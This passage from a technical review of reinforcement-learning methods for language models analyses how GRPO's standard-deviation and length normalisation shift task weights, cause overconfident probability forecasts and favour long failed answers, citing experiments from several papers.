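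An advantage multiplies $u_i$, the direction that makes trajectory $i$ more probable, which statisticians call the score vector. Let $\bar u_+$ be the average of these vectors over the successes and $\bar u_-$ their average over the failures. The update for the group is then

$$g=\frac1G\sum_i A_iu_i=\frac1G\left[k\,\frac{G-k}{G\sigma}\,\bar u_+-(G-k)\,\frac{k}{G\sigma}\,\bar u_-\right]=\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2\sigma}\,(\bar u_+-\bar u_-).$$

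The fraction at the end is $\sigma^2/\sigma$, so

$$g_{\text{GRPO}}=\sigma\,(\bar u_+-\bar u_-),\qquad g_{\text{Dr. GRPO}}=\sigma^2\,(\bar u_+-\bar u_-).$$

Both updates move the model away from the failures and towards the successes. Subtracting the mean reward alone scales this movement by the variance of the group's rewards, while also dividing by the standard deviation scales it by the standard deviation instead. This is exact for any group size and any model, provided the rewards are 0 or 1 and the update is the first after sampling, before clipping can act.

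For a group of eight, the coefficients are as follows.

| Successes in eight | GRPO coefficient | Share of the even split's | Dr. GRPO coefficient | Share of the even split's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.331 | 66% | 0.109 | 44% |
| 2 or 6 | 0.433 | 87% | 0.188 | 75% |
| 3 or 5 | 0.484 | 97% | 0.234 | 94% |
| 4 | 0.500 | 100% | 0.250 | 100% |

GRPO makes smaller updates on nearly decided tasks than on evenly split ones, but dividing by the standard deviation narrows the gap. In the table, a group with one success has 66 per cent of the even split's coefficient under GRPO, compared with 44 per cent without the division. The nearly decided task therefore gets about 1.5 times the relative weight it otherwise would. People often mistake this difficulty bias for a claim that GRPO makes its largest updates on nearly decided tasks.

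The mistake probably comes from looking at individual advantages. A lone success among eight attempts has an advantage of +2.65, while each success in an evenly split group has +1. But the evenly split group has four successes, so its positive advantages add up to 4, compared with 2.65 for the group with one success. Dividing these totals by eight gives the coefficients 0.5 and 0.331.

The coefficients determine the relative size of the updates only if $\bar u_+-\bar u_-$ is equally long in both groups, and in a large model it may not be. With one success, $\bar u_+$ is the direction of a single trajectory and includes all its accidental features, some of which would cancel in an average over four. In the extreme case where the score vectors of all eight trajectories are equally long and at right angles to each other, $\bar u_+-\bar u_-$ is longer for the lopsided group by just enough to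 offset its smaller coefficient. GRPO's update then has the same length for every mixed group, so even here the nearly decided task doesn't get a larger update. The extra length is also sampling noise, which averages out over many groups, so the coefficients are still the right way to compare the systematic part of the update.

### The arcsine objective

Over many groups, these updates add up to the gradient of some objective. Let $p$ be the agent's success rate on a task. In large groups, the centred update approaches $\nabla p$ on average and $\sigma$ approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so GRPO's update approaches

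$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big).$$

The equality follows from the chain rule, because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dr. GRPO maximises the average of $p$ over tasks, and GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng had already established this large-group result, and Bay and Yearick give the formula for groups of ordinary size.

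Statisticians have long used the same function, the arcsine transformation, to make proportions comparable. The proportion of successes in $G$ attempts varies by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/G}$, which is largest at $p=0.5$. After the transformation, the standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt G$ for nearly every $p$. GRPO in effect measures progress on each task in units of that task's random variation.

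Both objectives are highest when the agent solves every task, but they weight improvements on individual tasks differently. Raising a success rate from 45 to 55 per cent adds 0.200 to the arcsine objective, while raising one from 5 to 15 per cent adds 0.344. Suppose a change to the model improves one task from 5 to 10 per cent and worsens another from 50 to 43 per cent. The average success rate falls by one percentage point, but the arcsine objective gains 0.192 on the first task and loses only 0.140 on the second. The change therefore raises GRPO's objective and lowers Dr. GRPO's.

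The large-group formula exaggerates the difference in weight between tasks at the group sizes that people use. It gives a task with a 5 per cent success rate a weight of 4.6 and a task with a 50 per cent success rate a weight of 2, a ratio of 2.3. In groups of eight, the standard deviation of a mixed group is never below 0.331, so a weight of 4.6 can't arise. Averaging the exact coefficients over all possible groups of eight gives a ratio of 1.33.

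Bay and Yearick find a similar gap in real data. They use Big-Math, which contains 215,608 mathematics problems and a Llama model's success rate over 64 attempts at each. If the difference $\bar u_+-\bar u_-$ has the same length for every problem, problems with success rates below 10 or above 90 per cent account for 13.9 per cent of the total update under Dr. GRPO and 24.7 per cent under GRPO in the large-group limit. In a simulation with groups of eight, they accounted for 14.3 per cent under Dr. GRPO and 17.0 per cent under GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shifts training towards the extremes, but by less than three percentage points at this group size.

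The same simulation trained a separate parameter for each of 6,000 artificial tasks. After 150 steps, the quarter of tasks that were hardest at the start had an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. Because the tasks shared no parameters, progress on one could not reduce success on another, so the simulation leaves out the conflict that makes the choice of weights matter. GRPO's coefficients are also at least twice as large as Dr. GRPO's, so if both methods used the same learning rate, larger steps would explain part of the apparent advantage of dividing by the standard deviation.

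### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

Removing the division restores the original objective only if each trajectory's reward is independent of the other trajectories. The proof that centring is harmless assumes this independence. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when rewards are not independent.

Their main example is a diversity bonus. Suppose a group has two answers, and both get a bonus if they differ. Subtracting the group mean cancels the bonus, because both answers have it, so the model never learns to vary its answers. Larger groups only partly solve this. If each answer's bonus is its average difference from the others, centred advantages keep one third of the bonus's proper weight in groups of four and three sevenths in groups of eight. The fraction stays below one half however large the group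 is.

Gao and colleagues tested this on survey questions, where the model had to reproduce the spread of human opinion. With two samples per question and no division by the standard deviation, training raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, because the model settled on the majority answer. Training that instead credited each answer with the change it made to the whole group's reward lowered the error to 0.08. Dr. GRPO's claim to be unbiased therefore holds for rewards that depend only on whether an attempt succeeds, but not for rewards that compare an agent's attempts with each other.

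### Scaling as an adaptive step size

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation as a way to set the step size for each task. Their argument concerns curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. A long step is likely to overshoot where the gradient changes quickly, but a longer step is safe where it changes slowly.

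Ge and colleagues prove that the curvature of a task's success rate $p$ is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$, the variance of its reward. Tasks with a success rate near 0 or 1 have low variance and therefore allow longer steps. Because the success rate and the curvature both change during a step, they also bound the curvature over a whole neighbourhood of the current parameters. That bound is proportional to $\sigma$, which supports dividing by $\sigma$ rather than by the variance.

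From this they derive a guarantee on how fast training approaches a point where the gradient vanishes. GRPO's bound is the bound for centring alone multiplied by 2.5 times the average standard deviation over tasks and training steps, so dividing by the standard deviation improves the guarantee whenever that average is below 0.4. In the runs where they measured the multiplier, it ended between 0.28 and 0.47.

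The proof assumes that the gradients of different tasks are orthogonal, so that a step on one task leaves the others unchanged. This rules out the conflict between tasks that the difficulty-bias criticism depends on. Ge and colleagues found that gradients were close to orthogonal at the start of training but became less so later. The curvature result is also only an upper bound. For example, a one-parameter task with an even split between success and failure has zero curvature, even though the bound is highest there.

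Their experiments are more useful because they change only the divisor. All the methods subtract the group mean, use groups of eight and train on mathematics questions with rewards of 0 or 1. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Model and test | Group's standard deviation | Batch's standard deviation | No division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, easier school problems | 97.2 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
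| 1.5 billion parameters, harder school problems | 87.1 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, MATH level 2 | 58.3 | 55.7 | 54.1 |
| 7 billion parameters, MATH training questions | 85.9 | 85.4 | 86.1 |

For the smaller model, dividing by the group's standard deviation scored 2.1 to 4.2 points higher than not dividing. Every method used the learning rate that worked best without division, so the tuning did not favour division. The gap appeared between steps 100 and 300, when success rates on different questions had spread out. For the larger model, the differences were within the variation between runs. That model could solve 68 per cent of the questions before training, so few questions still produced a mix of successes and failures, and those had similar success rates. In a separate experiment on harder questions, dividing scored about 6 points higher on a held-out test, but each method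 was run only once.

These results count against the claim that dividing by the standard deviation is harmful for pass/fail rewards. The division either made no clear difference or helped by a few points. The results may not hold for agents, whose rewards often combine success with smaller terms for format, efficiency or tool use.

Ge and colleagues also found a way to divide by $\sigma$ without changing the original objective. They sample tasks with probability proportional to $\sigma$ and then divide each task's update by $\sigma$. A task with half the standard deviation is sampled half as often but gets twice the weight, so the average update again points along the gradient of the average success rate. In the larger model's three-run test, this version reached 87.1 per cent, one percentage point above the version without division. Much of that small lead probably comes from skipping questions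 the model has already solved.

### One divisor for the whole batch

Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch is a compromise between GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Every task in the batch has the same divisor, so the division doesn't change their relative weights. Multiplying all the rewards by ten still leaves the advantages unchanged, so engineers don't have to readjust the learning rate when they change the reward scale.

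Suppose a batch contains two groups of eight attempts. In the first, four succeed with a reward of 1 and four fail with 0. In the second, all eight succeed, but four of them lose 0.01 for making an extra tool call. Dividing by each group's standard deviation gives advantages of ±1 in both groups. Dividing instead by the standard deviation of all sixteen rewards, 0.43, gives ±1.16 in the first group and ±0.012 in the second, so correctness still matters a hundred times as much as the tool call.

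This works only if the batch contains some large reward differences. If rewards within each group differed only because of tool calls, and every group had the same average reward, the batch's standard deviation would also be small, and dividing by it would magnify the tool-call differences as before. Reward models trained on preferences cause another problem because they can add a different arbitrary offset to each prompt's rewards. Ge and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of the raw rewards, which includes differences in level between tasks, so these offsets would increase the divisor and shrink every advantage in the batch. Computing the standard deviation after subtracting each group's mean avoids this.

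In Ge and colleagues' tests, batch-level scaling came between the other two methods for the smaller model and was not clearly different from them for the larger one. The case for batch-level scaling is stronger when rewards contain terms of very different sizes, but those tests did not include such rewards.

### Agent recipes in 2026

Two agent systems from September 2026 still divide by the group's standard deviation. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), from vivo AI Lab, describes an agent that operates phone apps and trains on hundreds of real phones. Each task has a group of eight trajectories. Half of a trajectory's reward is the share of necessary sub-goals it reaches, and the other half is the number of necessary sub-goals divided by the number of steps it takes.

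These equal weights set a trade-off between completing a task and completing it efficiently, but normalisation preserves that trade-off only within a group. In a task with ten necessary sub-goals, if all eight trajectories reach every sub-goal, four in 10 steps and four in 12, the rewards are 1 and 0.917. If four trajectories reach all ten sub-goals and four reach only five, all in 10 steps, the rewards are 1 and 0.75. The advantages are ±1 in both cases, although the reward gap is three times larger in the second. The recipe partly limits this problem by discarding groups whose success rate is too high or too low, which would probably exclude the first group.

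BlueLM-GUI has a second advantage term with a more striking distortion. A language model rates each step +1 if it was necessary, 0 if it was useless but harmless, and −1 if it was harmful. The training code centres these ratings within the trajectory and divides them by their standard deviation. In a trajectory with nineteen necessary steps and one useless step, the useless step gets −4.36. In a trajectory with ten necessary and ten harmful steps, each harmful step gets only −1. The useless step thus gets a penalty more than four times as large as a harmful step in a much worse trajectory.

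In *VideoGen-Agent*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) train an agent that makes videos by calling search, simulation and video-generation tools. They use groups of six and divide by the group's standard deviation. To put the six task categories on comparable scales, they then normalise the advantages again within each category, using all the agent's tokens from that category in the batch.

The second normalisation can't restore the reward unit, which the first division has already removed. It mostly corrects for the effects of trajectory length and of groups whose rewards are all equal. Its statistics also come from little data, since a batch of ten prompts has only one or two from each category.

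Neither recipe is strong evidence that agents benefit from the division. The ablations in the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* concern pre-training, context, the data mixture, the training environment and the reliability of the reward, while those that Li and colleagues highlight concern training stages and reward components. Other researchers have dropped the division, including Gao and colleagues, who still call the centred version GRPO. Anyone comparing two agents trained with "GRPO" therefore has to check whether both were trained with the division.

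## Probability forecasts: how scaling produces overconfidence

On pass/fail tasks, dividing by the group's standard deviation changes how much each task counts, and Ge and colleagues found that this can help. But when a model forecasts the probability of an event, one outcome determines the rewards of all the forecasts in the group, and their standard deviation depends on which outcome occurred. The division therefore changes how much each possible outcome of the same question counts, which can teach the model the wrong probability even if it trains on only one question.

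### The Uncalibrated Reasoning experiments

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability that the answer to a question is yes. The training data contain one yes or no answer for each question, but not the probability of yes. A model that states a probability $q$ receives a log-likelihood reward, which is $\log q$ if the answer is yes and $\log(1-q)$ if it is no.

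One experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen rate of yes answers. A table of adjustable parameters stood in for the language model and picked one of 99 forecasts, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. The other experiment used Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, and data from a genetic screen. The model predicted whether suppressing a particular gene in a cell would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. Half of the answers were yes, and the test questions were about suppressed genes that were not in the training data.

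The main measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Forecasts are sorted into ten bins, and ECE is the average gap between a bin's mean forecast and its actual frequency of yes answers, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen yes question has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen no question, so 0.5 is chance. Accuracy is the share of forecasts on the correct side of 0.5.

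| Data and measure | GRPO | GRPO without scaling | RLOO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, ECE | 0.239 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Artificial data, AUROC | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Artificial data, accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Genetic data, ECE | 0.292 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| Genetic data, AUROC | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Genetic data, accuracy | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

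On the artificial data, the GRPO-trained model forecast 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. True rates above one half average about 0.75, so a forecast of 0.99 is about 0.24 too high on average, which explains the size of the error. Accuracy is unaffected because the forecasts stay on the correct side of 0.5, but AUROC falls because a model with only two forecasts can't rank a 60 per cent category below a 90 per cent one.

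The two versions of GRPO differ only in the division, so this comparison isolates its effect much better than the one between GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Bereket and Leskovec also repeated the artificial experiment with ten updates per batch and a very tight clipping threshold, to check whether clipping could be responsible. The results hardly changed.

GRPO's error of 0.292 on the genetic data would probably have been smaller if training had stopped sooner. Bereket and Leskovec chose the best checkpoint for the other three methods and evaluated GRPO at the same point, although GRPO's reward on validation questions had started to fall early in training.

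### Why the log-likelihood reward is calibrated

Let $p$ be the true probability of yes. The expected reward for a forecast $q$ is $p\log q+(1-p)\log(1-q)$, and its slope is

$$\frac{p}{q}-\frac{1-p}{1-q}=\frac{p-q}{q(1-q)}.$$

The slope is positive when $q$ is below $p$, negative when it is above, and zero at $q=p$, so the model maximises its expected reward by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a reward with this property a strictly proper scoring rule.

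Suppose the answer is yes with probability $p=0.7$ and the model forecasts 0.7. Raising the forecast increases the reward at a rate of $1/0.7=1.43$ if the answer is yes and reduces it at a rate of $1/0.3=3.33$ if the answer is no. Weighted by the probability of each answer, both rates equal 1 (0.7 × 1.43 and 0.3 × 3.33), so the two effects cancel on average. This requires a larger rate for the rarer answer, so the reward must be measured in the same unit after either answer.

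### How scaling removes the balance

Now suppose that the forecasts $q_1,\dots,q_G$ in a group lie close to their mean $\bar q$ and have standard deviation $s$. The logarithm is nearly a straight line over such a short range. If the answer is yes, then

$$R_i-\mu\approx\frac{q_i-\bar q}{\bar q},\qquad \sigma\approx\frac{s}{\bar q},\qquad A_i\approx\frac{q_i-\bar q}{s}.$$

If the answer is no, then

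$$R_i-\mu\approx-\frac{q_i-\bar q}{1-\bar q},\qquad \sigma\approx\frac{s}{1-\bar q},\qquad A_i\approx-\frac{q_i-\bar q}{s}.$$

The factors $1/\bar q$ and $1/(1-\bar q)$ made a no pull harder than a yes, and the division cancels both of them. Each outcome now pushes equally strongly, in opposite directions. Averaging over the two outcomes gives

$$\mathbb{E}[A_i]\approx\big(p-(1-p)\big)\frac{q_i-\bar q}{s}=(2p-1)\,\frac{q_i-\bar q}{s}.$$

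With centring alone, the factor in front of $q_i-\bar q$ would be the earlier slope, $p/\bar q-(1-p)/(1-\bar q)$, which changes sign when $\bar q$ passes the true probability $p$. With scaling as well, the factor is $2p-1$, which doesn't depend on the current forecast. For $p=0.7$ it is +0.4, whether the model's forecasts are around 0.6, 0.7 or 0.95, so training keeps reinforcing the highest forecast in the group until the model reaches the top of the scale. For any $p$ below one half, the factor is negative and the forecast falls to the bottom.

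For a group of two, the advantages can be calculated without approximation because, as Gao and colleagues point out, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the reward difference. Suppose $p=0.7$ and the model forecasts 0.7 once and 0.9 once. The table shows the advantage of the overconfident forecast, 0.9. The correct forecast, 0.7, has the same advantage with the opposite sign.

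| Answer | Probability | Advantage of 0.9 after centring | After centring and scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 70% | +0.126 | +1 |
| No | 30% | −0.549 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.077 | +0.40 |

The forecast of 0.9 wins more often, but its losses are larger. With centring alone, the size of those losses affects the update, so training discourages the forecast. Scaling removes the effect of size, so only the number of wins matters and training encourages the forecast.

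The same happens with the Brier reward, which is minus the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). For closely spaced forecasts, its slopes are $2(1-\bar q)$ after a yes and $-2\bar q$ after a no, and its standard deviations are $2(1-\bar q)s$ and $2\bar q s$. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the slope, so the factor is again $2p-1$. Changing to another smooth scoring rule would therefore not solve the problem.

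### Comparison with the published proofs

Bereket and Leskovec make different assumptions in their own proof. They let the forecasts be any distance apart, but they assume the group is large enough that its standard deviation is close to the average value, and they ignore the dependence between the group's mean and its standard deviation. They find that GRPO multiplies the yes part of the average advantage by about $1/\sigma_1$ and the no part by about $1/\sigma_0$, where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the standard deviations of the rewards after a yes and after a no. Substituting $s/\bar q$ for $\sigma_1$ and $s/(1-\bar q)$ for $\sigma_0$ gives the factor $2p-1$.

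They then estimated the advantages by simulation, with $p=0.7$ and groups of 1,000. When the forecasts were spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.99, the two standard deviations were about equal and scaling did little harm. When the forecasts were concentrated around 0.7, GRPO overestimated the advantage of higher forecasts, and more so when they were concentrated near 1. The derivation for closely spaced forecasts also holds for small groups, such as the groups of four in the genetic experiment, but it does not describe a model whose forecasts still vary widely. Together, the simulation and the derivation suggest that GRPO can first improve such a model and then push its forecasts past the true probability.

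*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to questions with more than two possible answers. In large groups, scaling distorts the probabilities the model is trained towards. Each answer's target is its true probability divided by the standard deviation of the rewards given when that answer proves correct, rescaled so that the targets sum to 1. For the yes/no question with $p=0.7$, closely spaced forecasts around 0.7 give a target of 0.845. Once the forecasts reach 0.845, the target is 0.927, and it always stays above the forecasts. With three or more answers, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or move probability from one answer to another, so overconfidence isn't guaranteed.

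### Which tasks the problem affects

The probability $p$ depends on what the model can infer from the question, so the event doesn't have to be random like a coin toss. Each question in the genetic experiment has one fixed answer, and the model saw the question again in each of 16 passes through the data. If 70 per cent of the questions the model can't distinguish from one another have the answer yes, 0.7 is the calibrated forecast for all of them. If the model can work out the answer, $p$ is in effect 0 or 1, and pushing the forecast to that extreme is correct.

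The argument does not apply to ordinary mathematics or coding tasks, where the model gives an answer instead of a probability and a correct attempt always receives more reward than an incorrect one. It also does not apply if the training data contain the true probability, though this is unknown for most real events. The forecast closest to the true probability then always receives the highest reward, and scaling cannot change that. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) compared training on single random outcomes with training on the underlying probabilities. With single outcomes, GRPO reached about 65 per cent correct after 512 examples. Training on the probabilities did better by about four times the standard deviation between runs.

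Stated probabilities are also different from token-level confidence, which is how strongly the model prefers one next token over the others. A model can be almost certain to write "70%", as a perfectly calibrated forecaster would be. The overconfidence result is about the stated number, so it doesn't show that GRPO makes token probabilities too extreme.

### Evidence from forecasting models and agents

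Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, found the same problem a few months before Bereket and Leskovec. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, using news headlines and a Brier reward. With GRPO, 39.3 per cent of its forecasts were below 10 or above 90 per cent, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without scaling, the share was 7.9 per cent. Some events are nearly certain, so these shares don't measure calibration directly. Removing the scaling also made some answers switch between English and Chinese or break into gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for this and trained on another 100,000 questions. The unscaled version then had an ECE of 0.054, compared with 0.089 for the model before training.

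The best replication in agents comes from Ye and colleagues. Their agent, built on the open model GLM-4.5-Air, searches a news archive, reads articles and runs calculations before giving a probability for each possible answer. They trained it with and without scaling, under both a Brier and a log-likelihood reward, in groups of 16. They evaluated it on 230 later events. The Brier score here is a loss from 0 to 2, so lower is better.

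| Training reward | Brier score with scaling | Brier score without scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The untrained agent scored 0.731 in the main evaluation, so training with scaling seems to have been worse than no training. Part of the gap under the Brier reward comes from invalid outputs, with 121 in 3,188 forecasts with scaling and 3 without. But the difference remained significant when Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts that were valid in both runs. The agents were about equally good at picking the most likely answer, but those trained with scaling were too confident in it, as the theory predicts for yes/no questions. This is good evidence that the problem persists in a realistic agent, where attempts in the same group may find different articles, although the confidence intervals don't cover variation between training runs.

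Other results are harder to interpret. *EmoCaliber* (2025) reports that a model trained to recognise emotions in images stated confidences mostly above 0.9 after standard GRPO training. The paper's fix both removed the scaling and changed the reward, so it doesn't show which one caused the overconfidence. *FutureWorld* (2026) reports that search agents trained with GRPO and a Brier reward became better at predicting real events. This would be evidence against the theory only if the training included the scaling, and even then an early improvement would fit the theory.

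### Agents that forecast their own success

An agent can also forecast whether its current attempt will succeed, which would help a controller decide when to hand over to a person. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter agent to state its probability of success at every step of household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The reward was a Brier score against the eventual result, plus small terms for format and for spreading out the stated probabilities. Hathidara centred the advantages but did not scale them.

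The ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Learning to state low numbers removed most of the error, because only 5.7 per cent of all steps belonged to successful attempts, while the untrained agent's average confidence was 47.5 per cent. The agent also became better at distinguishing steps in successful attempts from steps in failed ones. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49 per cent to between 56 and 66 per cent. Hathidara had no online run with scaling, so these results show that centring can work but not that scaling would have failed.

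The derivation above doesn't carry over directly, because each attempt in the group has its own outcome. In a group with both successes and failures, scaling divides all the rewards by the same standard deviation, so a confident failure still loses more than a confident success gains. The problem returns when every attempt has the same outcome. A task with a 20 per cent success rate fails in all six attempts of a group 26 per cent of the time. The rewards in such a group differ only because the stated confidences differ, so their standard deviation is small. Dividing by it would magnify the push towards zero confidence. Mixed groups would have a much larger standard deviation, so their updates would be too weak to balance this push. Scaling would therefore probably make these agents overconfident too, but this still needs to be tested.

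Removing the division doesn't improve calibration if the reward ignores the agent's stated confidence. *Closing the Reflection Gap* (2026) traces poor calibration in agents to training on task outcomes alone and adds a calibration bonus to the reward. Without that bonus, a successful attempt earns the same reward whether the agent gave itself a 10 or a 90 per cent chance, so changing the baseline or divisor can't teach it which estimate was right.

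## Length normalisation and long failed trajectories

Two training runs that assign the same advantages can still train the agent differently if they average the loss over tokens differently. The original GRPO divides each trajectory's loss by its length, so a long failure gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, and a short success gets a larger reward per token than a long one. Dr. GRPO drops both this division and the division by the standard deviation. Researchers disagree about how much dividing by length matters, and on at least one agent benchmark, keeping it works much better.

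### Three ways to average the loss

Suppose trajectory $i$ contains $L_i$ tokens written by the agent, all with advantage $A_i$. The averaging scheme sets the weight of each token in the update.

- Per-trajectory averaging, as in the original GRPO, gives each token a weight of $A_i/(G L_i)$.
- Token-level averaging gives it $A_i/\sum_j L_j$, where the sum is the group's total number of tokens. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, adopted this in March 2025.
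- Dr. GRPO gives it $A_i/(GC)$, where $C$ is a constant such as the maximum number of tokens the model may write.

*ARLArena* (2026), a study of stability in agent training, describes per-trajectory and token-level averaging as the two most common choices in practice.

An example group has four trajectories. Two succeed, with 1,250 tokens each, and two fail, one with 500 tokens and the other with 5,000. Each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The group has 8,000 tokens in total, and $C$ is 10,000. The table shows the weights of the two failures, with per-token weights in millionths.

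| Averaging | Per token, 500-token failure | Per token, 5,000-token failure | Whole 500-token failure | Whole 5,000-token failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per trajectory (GRPO) | −500 | −50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Token-level (DAPO) | −125 | −125 | −0.0625 | −0.625 |
| Constant divisor (Dr. GRPO) | −25 | −25 | −0.0125 | −0.125 |

Suppose the two failures begin identically and then diverge at one token. Under per-trajectory averaging, the token that leads to the short failure gets ten times the penalty of the token that leads to the long one. Training therefore shifts the model towards the long failure, although both earned the same reward. The other two schemes penalise both tokens equally and favour neither failure. They give the long failure ten times the total weight because it contains ten times as many decisions. This is consistent with the policy gradient, which requires $u(\tau)$ to be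 a sum over tokens with no division by length.

The small numbers in the last row don't mean that Dr. GRPO learns slowly. In *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) prove that multiplying all rewards by a constant hardly affects training with AdamW, the usual optimiser, if there is no KL penalty. AdamW divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a constant factor in the loss also cancels.

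DAPO divides the loss of every trajectory in a group by the group's total token count, so a token in a task whose group contains 80,000 tokens gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a task whose group contains 8,000. Averaging over all the tokens in a batch avoids this by giving every task the same divisor, as a batch-level standard deviation does.

Per-trajectory averaging also affects text that successes and failures share. If all four trajectories start with the same token, weights of equal size cancel and the token's probability does not change. With per-trajectory averaging, the weights are +200, +200, −500 and −50, which add up to −150, so training makes the shared opening less likely. Fontana and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which short successes outweigh the failures and training reinforces the opening. For an agent, that opening might be its first search query, and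 the update to it would then depend on how long each trajectory continued afterwards.

### The objective behind per-trajectory averaging

The expected update under per-trajectory averaging is the gradient of a different objective. If $b$ is a fixed baseline, the identity behind the policy gradient gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-b}{L}\,u(\tau)\right]=\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-b}{L}\right].$$

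The agent therefore maximises its reward above the baseline, divided by the number of tokens. With a baseline of $b=0.5$, a failure is worth −0.001 if it has 500 tokens and −0.0001 if it has 5,000. A success of $L$ tokens is worth $0.5/L$, so the agent gains by making its failures longer and its successes shorter.

Subtracting the group mean favours long failures when the loss is also divided by length. Without a baseline, a failure with zero reward would contribute no gradient, whatever its length. The proof that a baseline doesn't bias the gradient relies on $\mathbb{E}[b\,u]$ being zero, where $u$ is the trajectory's score function. That proof applies when every token has the same weight, but dividing by the length $L$ changes the term to $\mathbb{E}[b\,u/L]$, which generally isn't zero.

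The effects on successes and failures can still cancel. Suppose the model adopts a wordier style that lengthens every attempt equally and doesn't affect the success rate $p$. With a baseline of $p$, the average of $R-b$ is zero, so the objective doesn't change. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that successes and failures contribute about equally to each GRPO update, so the bias has little effect. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of single tokens.

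The cancellation no longer holds when the model can behave differently in attempts that are likely to fail. Writing more after a mistake reduces the penalty per token without lengthening successful attempts. The bias should therefore mainly lengthen failed attempts, with a smaller effect on average length.

### Measurements in mathematics

This fits Liu and colleagues' comparison of GRPO with Dr. GRPO, in which Dr. GRPO made incorrect answers much shorter. A three-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining also wrote longer answers under GRPO than under Dr. GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation is unlikely to be the cause, because it changes the weight of a whole group and can't favour a long failure over a short one in the same group.

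Liu and colleagues also found the division by length in five popular implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence fills a context of fixed length, so the divisor is constant.

Other measurements are consistent with the bias but don't isolate it. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that when a small Qwen model was trained with per-trajectory averaging, its incorrect answers tended to be longer than its correct ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two versions of a simpler training method and found that the model wrote more when it learned from both correct and incorrect answers than when it learned only from correct ones. This suggests that penalising failures contributes to length.

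Answers can also get longer because longer ones are more often right. *Cliff* (2026) calculates the net pressure on length from GRPO's advantages and concludes that training lengthens answers only when correct ones are longer than incorrect ones. Growth in average length is therefore weak evidence of a bias, weaker than growth in the length of failures alone.

*DAPO* gives two reasons for token-level averaging. Very long answers often contain gibberish and repetition, which per-trajectory averaging penalises too weakly, and the model also learns too little from good reasoning in long correct answers. In experiments with a 32-billion-parameter model, adding token-level averaging raised the AIME 2024 score only from 41 to 42. The paper describes more stable training and healthier growth in answer length as the larger benefits. The training setup already included a penalty for overlong answers,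 which may have solved part of the problem.

### Length and the sign of the reward

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that negative rewards lead to longer answers and positive rewards to shorter ones, so a model trained on problems it can't solve will write longer and longer answers. They note that incorrect answers are longer even in models not built for long reasoning. Phi-4, for example, averages 529 tokens for correct answers on the MATH500 benchmark and 1,107 for incorrect ones.

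The main experiment used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every attempt received a final reward of −0.5. The loss fell as the answers grew longer.

They explain this with a theorem about PPO's advantages. PPO's $\lambda$ setting controls how far the final reward spreads back through the answer. At the common value of 0.95, the reward mainly affects the last 20 or so tokens, and the advantages add up to about $20R$, where $R$ is the final reward minus the value model's last prediction. Averaged over an answer of $T$ tokens, the loss is about $-20R/T$. If $R$ is −0.5, the loss is about 0.02 for a 500-token answer and 0.002 for a 5,000-token answer.

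The $T$ in the denominator comes from averaging the loss over the answer's length, which the theorem assumes. Without the averaging, the loss would be about 10 at both lengths. The explanation for PPO therefore depends on the same division that Liu and colleagues criticise. The experiment doesn't show why answers got longer either, because this formula makes the loss fall whenever they do, whatever the cause. An accurate value model would also learn to predict −0.5 on these problems, making $R$ zero.

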